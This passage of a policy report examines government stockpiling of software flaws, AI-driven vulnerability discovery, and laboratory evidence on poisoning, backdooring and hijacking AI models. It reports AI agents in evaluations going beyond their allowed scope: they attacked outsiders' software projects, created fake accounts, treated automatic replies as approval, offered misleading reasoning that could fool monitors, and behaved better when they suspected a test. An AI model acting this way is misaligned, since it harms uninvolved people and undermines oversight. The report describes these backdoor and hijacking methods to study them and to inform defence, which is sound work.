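Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of flaw each study covers. Many people who report bugs use similar automatic tools, which tend to find the same errors. Exploit developers who work for governments want flaws that others will miss, and some take pride in analysing code by hand. Figures that Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, gave Herr and colleagues fit this explanation. Its researchers rediscovered the most serious flaws 16.9% of the time, against 28.1% for the next tier.

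Counting rules also affect the results, because hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a patch is out. Public bug reports therefore capture only rediscoveries made between the first report and the patch. One person connected with OpenSSL suggested that this period could be as short as seven days for open-source projects, which would hide many rediscoveries. Even so, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month, whereas the private collection lost less than 1% of its flaws in 90 days. Herr and colleagues found this gap striking even after allowing for the different methods.

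Neither study measures the chance that a hostile state has found the same flaw, which is what a government most needs to know. Ablon and Bogart used public researchers as a substitute for adversaries and called the underlying assumption weak. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also notes that their question doesn't quite match the one that most concerns critics of secrecy. The overlap between two intelligence services could be higher, because they want access to similar targets, or lower, because each may stop searching a product once it has a few good flaws. The low rediscovery rate of 0.06 in the worked example above is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for rival states.

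### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) spent more than five years using EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Early versions crashed so many target computers that a senior supervisor had to approve each use. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. This account comes from the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a syndicated Washington Post story that relies heavily on anonymous former employees. One of them said that if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it against the United States, the whole Department of Defense would have been vulnerable.

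The danger came from a leak that began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing the NSA's hacking tools. When the agency learned that the stolen tools included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. According to Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, the group published EternalBlue a month after the patch, and the WannaCry attack followed a month later. Reports of WannaCry began to spread on 12 May. It combined the exploit with self-spreading code, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It disrupted British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and tax offices in Brazil.

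WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine. That count is a poor guide to the harm, because an office laptop and a computer in an operating theatre each count as one. The NotPetya attack in June 2017 also used EternalBlue, but it could spread with stolen passwords as well, which the Windows patch did not prevent. The total losses from both attacks would therefore overstate the harm caused by the NSA's secrecy. The relevant figure is the loss that earlier disclosure would have prevented, which is much harder to estimate.

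The Conversation argues that if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, users would have had much more time to update, and far more of them would have been protected. That is very likely true, but earlier disclosure would have reduced the damage without eliminating it, because some owners never install patches. WannaCry spread two months after the patch came out, and Ablon and Bogart mention that Conficker, an older worm, was still on nearly a million machines six years after its discovery and the patch. The timing of the leak was lucky for the United States, because the military and other institutions had replaced much of their most vulnerable software by 2017. A leak in 2014 could have done far more harm there.

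The NSA was also able to warn Microsoft, which could write a patch that removed the flaw and protected anyone who installed it from EternalBlue. If an attack on a widely used AI model leaked, its maker would probably have no equivalent fix.

Both studies of rediscovery leave out leaks, although a leak caused the best-known disaster. Leaks also carry a different kind of risk, because a thief can take a whole collection of flaws at once, whereas independent researchers find them one at a time. Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested in 2016, had allegedly taken nearly all of the agency's hacking tools. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak, only one had already been discovered in use and patched. They warn against reading much into such a small sample, but it suggests that flaws can stay secret through years of searching by outsiders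 and then all be exposed at once.

### What the secrecy bought

Former NSA employees told the Washington Post that the intelligence from EternalBlue was "unreal", and one compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the agency's deputy director, said disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". None of them described a particular operation or what it achieved, and outsiders have no way to check their claims. They may well be right, but people who spent their careers using such tools have reason to value them highly.

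Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, gave a more useful explanation in the same story. He said flaws in widely used software can provide some of the most valuable intelligence because they open up more targets, but they also do more harm if they leak. In the worked example, benefit and exposure were separate numbers, but Jain's point is that they tend to rise together. The same should hold for AI, where an attack on a widely used model would be more valuable to a spy than an attack on an obscure one, and more dangerous at home if it leaked.

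The Stuxnet worm used four zero-days in Microsoft products to get into Iran's nuclear programme and sabotage it, but Slayton estimates that the delay was short. The NSA used EternalBlue to collect information quietly, and it remained useful for more than five years. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises the AI company Anthropic, says that the main advantage of cyber operations comes from slowly collecting information and shaping the environment, more than from causing spectacular blackouts. These two cases fit his view but can't prove it. If his view also holds for AI, a flaw that lets a state read a foreign AI agent's files for years may be more valuable than one that blinds a sensor once.

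Officials also say that they keep few of the flaws they find. Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* cites Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, as saying the agency disclosed 91%. His predecessor, Keith Alexander, put the figure at about 90%. These percentages count every flaw equally, so an agency could disclose nine minor flaws, keep one as powerful as EternalBlue and still report a rate of 90%.

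### AI-driven discovery in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old, and one in the video software FFmpeg was 16. Mythos also turned flaws it had found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the company judged the model too dangerous for public release and gave access only to about 50 organisations, including major software vendors that could patch their products before adversaries caught up.

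Buchanan says a state with such a model would "almost by definition" find flaws that nobody else knew about, and that its intelligence services should use them to establish a quiet, lasting presence in foreign networks. This advantage lasts only while no other state has a comparable model, because rivals with one can search the same code and may find the same flaws.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards industrial-scale use of AI by attackers. Google's announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, said the company had for the first time identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), a summary by a member of Google's team, describes the attacker as a cybercriminal. Google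 said the attacker had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but that its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

Accounts of the flaw differ. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the exploit would have bypassed two-factor authentication across Google products. GMT8 Press (2026) instead places the flaw in software widely used to manage computer systems, and says Google warned that software's developers. The second account seems more likely, because Google would have little reason to warn an outside developer about a flaw in its own products. GMT8 Press also reports that Google was "highly confident" that AI had helped to find the flaw as well as exploit it. The evidence is one foiled attack in which AI's role was inferred by Google, which sells both AI and security services. It shows that criminals can probably use AI this way, but not how often they do.

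Google's later reports are mainly about speed. Its third-quarter report, covered by CyberInsider, describes a criminal who used a group of cooperating AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. In November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported Google's finding that an AI framework had turned flaws into working attacks without human direction, and that both state-backed and criminal groups were increasingly adopting generative AI. Turning a flaw into an attack is a different task from finding it, and attackers can do it with flaws that are already public. In that case, the organisations at risk are those that have not yet patched.

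Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, describes cyber operations as a race between attackers who know of a flaw and defenders who must find it, fix it and distribute the fix. AI seems to be speeding up the attackers' work more than the distribution of fixes. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. WannaCry still infected many computers two months after the patch came out, and operators of industrial control systems often keep old software for much longer because updates interrupt their work. A patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. If they can build an exploit in hours rather than weeks, disclosure becomes riskier for anyone slow to update, though it remains the only way to get the flaw fixed.

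### Whether secrets now expire sooner

Mythos found bugs that had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests, which is indirect evidence that AI has shortened the life of secret flaws. A direct test would repeat the 2017 measurements on a private collection of exploits from before and after Mythos.

"Thousands of flaws" is hard to interpret without knowing how many remain. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, falling by a factor of ten or a hundred after thorough review. At one bug per ten thousand lines, a product with 50 million lines would contain 5,000 bugs, though only some would help an attacker. Thousands of discoveries spread across every major system could therefore miss most secret flaws.

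Sceptics also question the discoveries themselves. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complain that Anthropic released only "a highlight reel". The company reported that security contractors agreed with Mythos's severity ratings 89% of the time, but it did not say how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable. In independent tests, similar models that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in patched code. If Mythos does the same, skilled people must sort through its output, and discovery remains slower and more expensive than the headline figures suggest.

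Schneier and Lie expect Mythos to work best on software that resembles its training data, such as popular open-source projects and major browsers. They expect it to be weaker on industrial control systems, medical devices and bank software, unless the user brings expert knowledge. This weakness matters to governments because some of their most valuable secret flaws may be in specialised foreign equipment. About 60% of the flaws in the BUSBY collection were in closed-source software, mostly from Microsoft, so it is also unclear how far successes on open-source code apply to similar collections.

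The security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This strengthens the case that flaws will stay secret for less time, because many more people can find them if cheap public models can. Sceptics also take it as evidence that Mythos was less of an advance than it appeared. However, the test doesn't show that the smaller models would have found the same flaws unaided, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced that it exists.

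Even a large rise in the risk of losing an exploit might not make secrecy pointless. If the yearly risk were constant, doubling it would cut an exploit's average life from 6.9 years to about 3.5, and quadrupling it would cut the average to about 1.7. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months. Some sellers already plan for losses. According to the Atlantic Council, the spyware company NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-days and moved from one to the next as technology companies patched them. AI could make replacements cheaper, and a government might then rely more on a steady supply of new flaws and less on a large stockpile.

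A government that can easily find another flaw loses less by disclosing one it already has. But Ablon and Bogart point out that if another flaw usually exists, disclosing one protects users only modestly. On the present evidence, flaws in popular open-source software probably stay secret for less time than they did in 2017. The evidence for this is much weaker for closed and specialised systems.

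### The secrets that nobody sees

The public knows about Stuxnet and EternalBlue because they got out. Outsiders can't study an operation that worked and stayed hidden, and Ablon and Bogart note that the known zero-day attacks are presumably only a subset of those that took place. The Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* records that officials have long refused to say how many zero-days they hold or how long they keep them. A history built from leaks and discovered attacks therefore makes secrecy look less successful than it may have been. The BUSBY data are also incomplete, because Ablon and Bogart received them without another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. If those were still in use, they may have been among the longest-lived, and the true average life could exceed 6.9 years.

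Some of the harm is hidden as well. A rival that finds the same flaw and uses it quietly leaves no public record, so the government that kept the flaw secret may never learn of the harm. Ablon and Bogart would still count such a flaw as alive, and Herr and colleagues would miss the second discovery because nobody reported it. Both rates therefore probably understate how often someone else finds a flaw, and nobody knows whether the hidden successes outweigh the hidden losses. The problem could be worse for attacks on AI systems, which may leave fewer traces than software exploits.

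## Laboratory experiments on how exploitable AI systems are

Outsiders cannot count the secret operations that failed or stayed hidden, but researchers who attack a model in a laboratory can record every attempt. Before relying on a design flaw, a government would want to know how much an attack costs, whether it transfers to a foreign system, how long it lasts and whether it affects only the target. The experiments provide more evidence about cost than about the other three questions.

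### What an attack costs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. The team came mainly from the company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute in London and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

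Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier experiment had let the attacker poison 0.1%, which for a model of that size would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

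A model that writes gibberish on cue would be little more than a nuisance to a rival. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it without training the models further. They tested harmful behaviour only in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. At that stage, poisoned examples made Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests when the trigger phrase was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data given to Llama grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In a real attack, the attacker would have to infiltrate the contractors who supply such examples, and Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration much less.

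They also did not test whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. A state might want an agent that acts maliciously only in certain circumstances, for example, and 250 documents may not be enough for that. An older experiment by Wan and colleagues came closer to something a propagandist could use. They gave chosen words and phrases a negative slant with as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples.

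Even so, this takes few resources for a state. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, so a state could probably place material where developers will collect it. It is harder to choose a behaviour that will be useful a year or more later, and to get the documents past whatever filters a foreign developer uses.

Hijacking a well-defended agent takes more skill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two new software flaws, which they first thought were useless because of the product's other protections. By combining the flaws with an agent hijacking, they could take over the computer in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user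 had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time.

At that rate, four independent attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time, which is enough for a spy who can retry unnoticed. The attack needed software flaws as well as a design flaw. Such an attack fails once any flaw it needs is fixed, so the maker can stop it with an ordinary software patch even if there is no fix for hijacking itself.

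### Whether it transfers

A state that cannot reach the real target has to develop its attack on another system and rely on it transferring to the target. *GARD*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes attacks as needing less and less knowledge of the system under attack. That trend helps a state with poor access, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

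Recent experiments show that the same attack methods work well on different models. Poisoning worked on models that Souly and colleagues trained, on an older open-source model called Pythia, and on two companies' products, though the team poisoned each model separately. A state could expect the same approach to work on a foreign model with similar effort, but it would still need access to that model's training data.

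There is weaker evidence that a particular attack carries over from one model to another. AISI tested whether AI agents working on a hacking exercise would attack people outside it (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). AISI had refined one set of scenarios until OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules, and OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, broke them in the same scenarios. So a situation tuned to expose one model's weakness can also expose its successor's, at least when both come from the same company.

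In a larger comparison, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted the forbidden attack in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Results from one model can therefore be a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

All eight models were American, as were the commercial models in the poisoning study, so neither set of results measures transfer between American and Chinese systems. A useful study would test transfer in both directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack developed on one Chinese model works in 60% of attempts against another Chinese model and 40% against an American one. Washington could use the first figure to judge how useful the attack is and the second to judge how exposed American systems are. The study would also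 need to run the same requests without the attack, because if a model misbehaves anyway, the attack will seem to transfer more often than it does.

### Whether it lasts

To see how well a backdoor survives, Souly and colleagues planted one that made Pythia switch from English to German, then kept training the model on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the training data. They tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor durable.

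The team did not test whether a backdoor survives the later fine-tuning that turns commercial models into helpful and harmless assistants, and they call previous findings inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors that make a model output gibberish did survive, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had not planted theirs during the main training. A state that poisons the public web would therefore have to wait for the finished product and try its trigger phrase to learn whether the backdoor had survived.

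Some changes to a model can activate a backdoor instead of erasing it. Engineers often compress a model by rounding its numbers so that it can run on a small device, such as a computer aboard a drone. Smith and Ingram cite experiments on language models and object detectors in which the compression itself triggered the backdoor. A buyer who tests only the full-size version could miss the backdoor.

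The United States has spent years looking for defences. DARPA (2019) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against attacks their designers had specified in advance. One product, according to DARPA (2021), was Armory, a public testbed where researchers can test a defence repeatedly against known attacks under different conditions. The programme also helped develop an existing software library that covers evasion, poisoning and model extraction. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, described techniques for defending models after training as "brand new".

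DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed GARD's defensive technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The handover suggests that officials found the work useful, but it is weak evidence of how many attacks the technology stops. GARD's clearest contribution is a better way to test whether a defence works, though its tools are public, so attackers can practise with them too. Published defences generally do badly against attackers who know how they work and adapt to them.

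A second programme, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), looked for backdoors, or "Trojans", in finished models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began it in 2019. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of an AI that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but has been altered to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

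According to Resilience Media (2026), the organisers built large collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and challenged outside teams to tell them apart. The teams were in a similar position to an agency that buys a model without knowing how its maker trained it. One of their main strategies was weight analysis, which examines a model's internal numbers. IARPA posted the results of each round on a public leaderboard and then studied the conditions under which the detectors worked. But the teams developed their detectors on data sets built for particular applications, and a foreign intelligence service would try to plant something that looked different.

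The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026) also reports on how common "natural" Trojans are. These are inputs that act like a trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. They make a detector's alarm harder to interpret, because it may reveal an ordinary weakness rather than an enemy's work. As an invented example, suppose an agency screens 1,000 models, of which 10 have a planted backdoor, with a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will raise about 59 alarms, only nine of them for planted backdoors. False alarms can outnumber real finds in this way in any search for something rare. A state that finds a natural Trojan also does not need to plant a backdoor.

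Poisoning favours the defender more than evasion does in one respect, because the attacker has to act before the model is finished. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. In evasion, the attacker looks for an input that defeats a model the defender has already released. The benefit of inspection depends on the defender's access, and a government that buys a foreign model may never see its training data. Filtering the data may also miss some attacks, because Bouaziz and colleagues have trained models to give chosen responses that never appeared in it.

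### Whether the effect stays on the target

A backdoor can be very precise within a model. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that closely resembled the real trigger, the models nearly always behaved normally. The models' general abilities also hardly changed. Confining a backdoor to one country would be much harder. Developers everywhere collect text from the public web, so documents that a state plants for a rival's next model may also end up in models built by the state's own companies. The state could warn those companies, but each warning would make the backdoor harder to keep secret.

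A state that sends an AI agent to carry out the attack also risks the agent choosing its own targets. This happened by accident in July 2026, when UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It ran seven models on them 122 times, with live internet access so that the agents could download tools. OpenAI counts 19 events in which models acted outside the exercise, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. In the worst, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created several fake accounts to press for its approval. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that a target relies on, and it was aimed at people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

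AISI then studied the behaviour in a simulation. Souly and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. In a typical one, the agent had a difficult hacking task, its earlier attempts had failed, and it appeared to have open internet access. The researchers switched off the models' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Some runs ended before the agent had finished trying, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

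Clearer orders made Astra attack far less often. In the ten scenarios that had most often led it to attack, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49, or about 8%. If an agent attacked outsiders at that rate in real operations, and each operation were independent, a state that ran twenty of them would have roughly a four in five chance of hitting at least one outsider.

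In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it took this as approval. Sometimes it did so after noting that no human had written the message. A rival might exploit this, because an agent that accepts a meaningless reply as permission might also accept forged approval.

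The follow-up by Järviniemi and colleagues used the same kind of test on models from both companies.

| Model | Maker | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
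| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's reasons for holding back were mostly practical, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way might have gone ahead.

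A model's account of the rules is a poor guide to its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation and gradually added evidence that the owner of the software project was a real person. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. When they let it carry on with the task, it attacked every time. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after they added a section to its notes telling it not to. It often justified the attack with bad arguments that the target was simulated, and such arguments can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning to catch misconduct.

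These rates are probably not reliable forecasts for real operations. Astra wrote in 89% of the follow-up runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because it believed nobody would be hurt. But it sometimes attacked targets it had described as real, and it once called a string of characters fake because it had miscounted them. The low rates for newer Anthropic models may be too low, because those models more often suspected a test of their good behaviour and may have behaved better as a result.

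OpenAI, by contrast, says in its safety overview that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in its evaluations. Both findings could be true, because AISI deliberately looked for situations likely to lead a model to break out, while a broad average includes many that aren't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A state planning an attack would care more about the kind of situation AISI tested, in which the target is hard, the first attempts have failed and there is an easier way in through someone else's system.

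### What laboratories cannot show about closed military systems

Researchers usually own the model they attack or can query it as often as they like. They choose the inputs, know when the model last changed and can check the result. An intelligence service working against a foreign air-defence system may have none of these advantages, and may not know what the sensors will detect during the attack. Smith and Ingram warn that academic work on attacks often ignores operating conditions, so the attacks may fail in real situations.

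Each unknown lowers the odds of success. As an invented example, suppose an attack works 90% of the time in the laboratory, has a 50% chance of transferring to the real model, a 70% chance of surviving the latest update and a 60% chance of working under the conditions on the day. If these are independent, the attack succeeds about 19% of the time. A real planner can get only the first of these figures from experiments. The other three depend on facts that the opponent keeps secret, and the planner may not discover an error in any of them until the operation fails.

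Building a realistic substitute is hard even with good access. AISI could read the full reasoning of the models it tested and repeatedly corrected mistakes in its simulation, yet Astra usually concluded that the results were fake. An image classifier would not draw that conclusion, but a substitute for it could still differ from the original in its camera, training pictures or how engineers compressed the model.

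The defending military has far fewer of these problems. It can run the same experiments on its own model, with real sensors and the operators who will use it, and repeat them after each update. A careful defender therefore learns more from laboratory methods than an attacker does, unless the attacker has stolen the model or both sides have bought the same one.

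## How governments look for flaws in foreign AI systems

A government can test a foreign AI model thoroughly if the developer releases the weights. Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have done this with leading models, and American and British officials have tested several of them and published the results. The tests cover commercial rather than military models, but they show in some detail how a state studies a rival's AI.

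### Who does the work

In the United States, much of the published work comes from CAISI, whose experts took over ChatGPT Agent in the experiment described earlier. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, which created it in June 2025 by renaming the AI Safety Institute. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department's aim of finding vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

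The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its duties, which include assessing what rivals' AI systems can do and what security vulnerabilities, including possible backdoors, and foreign influence could come from using them. The centre also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on test methods and tests. The wording is defensive because it concerns the danger to people who use a rival's AI.

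CAISI has skilled staff but little power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says it is sidelined because nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has to listen to it. The UK's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer also reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. If so, the ban was short or incomplete, because CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July and September. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information.

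Other public programmes describe their work as protective. The NSA's AI Security Center, announced in 2023, promotes the secure use of AI by defence agencies and their suppliers. DARPA's SABER programme aims to build a team that attacks the US military's own battlefield AI under realistic conditions. In Britain, the Laboratory for AI Security Research brings universities together with government bodies, including the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Intelligence services may well study foreign AI in order to attack it, but they would have little reason to disclose it.

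### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

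In a hijacking test, CAISI counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login details.

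CAISI also found that, under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This result mainly concerns misuse by the model's own users. Hijacking would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service that wanted to spy on a company using DeepSeek agents.

Such a service would also need to know how often attacks succeed, because the same ratio can describe very different success rates. If one attack in a hundred worked on American models, "12 times more likely" would mean 12%, and if one in twenty worked, it would mean 60%.

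### Objections to the comparison

The announcement was plainly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The choice of subject was political too, since the president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. According to MeriTalk, the agency described the results as preliminary and said they were not an endorsement of any system or developer.

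CAISI's later tests are good evidence that it does not publish only bad news about China. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but CAISI (2026) found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. The results on hijacking changed even more. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers used the best of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each situation and never hijacked the model.

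A technical objection is harder to answer. In the hijacking and misuse tests for the GLM-5.2 report, the American models had their makers' outer protections, such as filters that block certain requests, while the Chinese models had none. CAISI's reason was that an organisation that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers gets it without those protections. The comparison is therefore useful to a buyer choosing between a download and an American subscription. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese companies train less secure models, because part of the gap may come from the filters. Testing all the models without filters, or all of them behind the same filter, would separate the effect of training from the effect of the filters.

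CAISI ran the downloaded model on its own servers, so the results also don't show how safe Z.ai's online service is. CAISI warned that tests of that service might come out differently, especially on security.

CAISI's own testing also found limits to GLM-5.2's good result. In one part of the test, an automated system invented attacks, tried them on the model and kept searching for stronger ones. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. This part covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, with five runs, so it gives a rough ranking at best.

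GLM-5.2's refusals were also uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit with no stated malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the result could do.

CAISI's mandate mentions backdoors, but its GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, hijacking, jailbreaks and refusals, not hidden triggers. The omission is understandable, since even purpose-built detectors have trouble telling a planted backdoor from a natural one. But it means a good hijacking score should not reassure a buyer who is worried about sabotage by the developer.

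### What the tests of cyber skill add

Much of the official testing of Chinese models measures what they can do rather than how they fail. Those results still matter to a state looking for flaws, because organisations worth spying on are more likely to use a capable model. If the model is open-weight, any government or criminal group that can afford to run it can also use its hacking skills.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AISI, found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated corporate networks. CAISI's estimates of the gap are similar for cyber skills and somewhat larger for general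 ability.

| Chinese model | Tester | Kind of task | Months behind leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields tested | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |

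DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, so developers had less chance to prepare for them. A government that relied on a foreign company's published scores could therefore misjudge the model badly.

AISI also compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. A long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But DeepSeek made less progress on each attempt, and 70 attempts would create a lot of detectable activity on a real network. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

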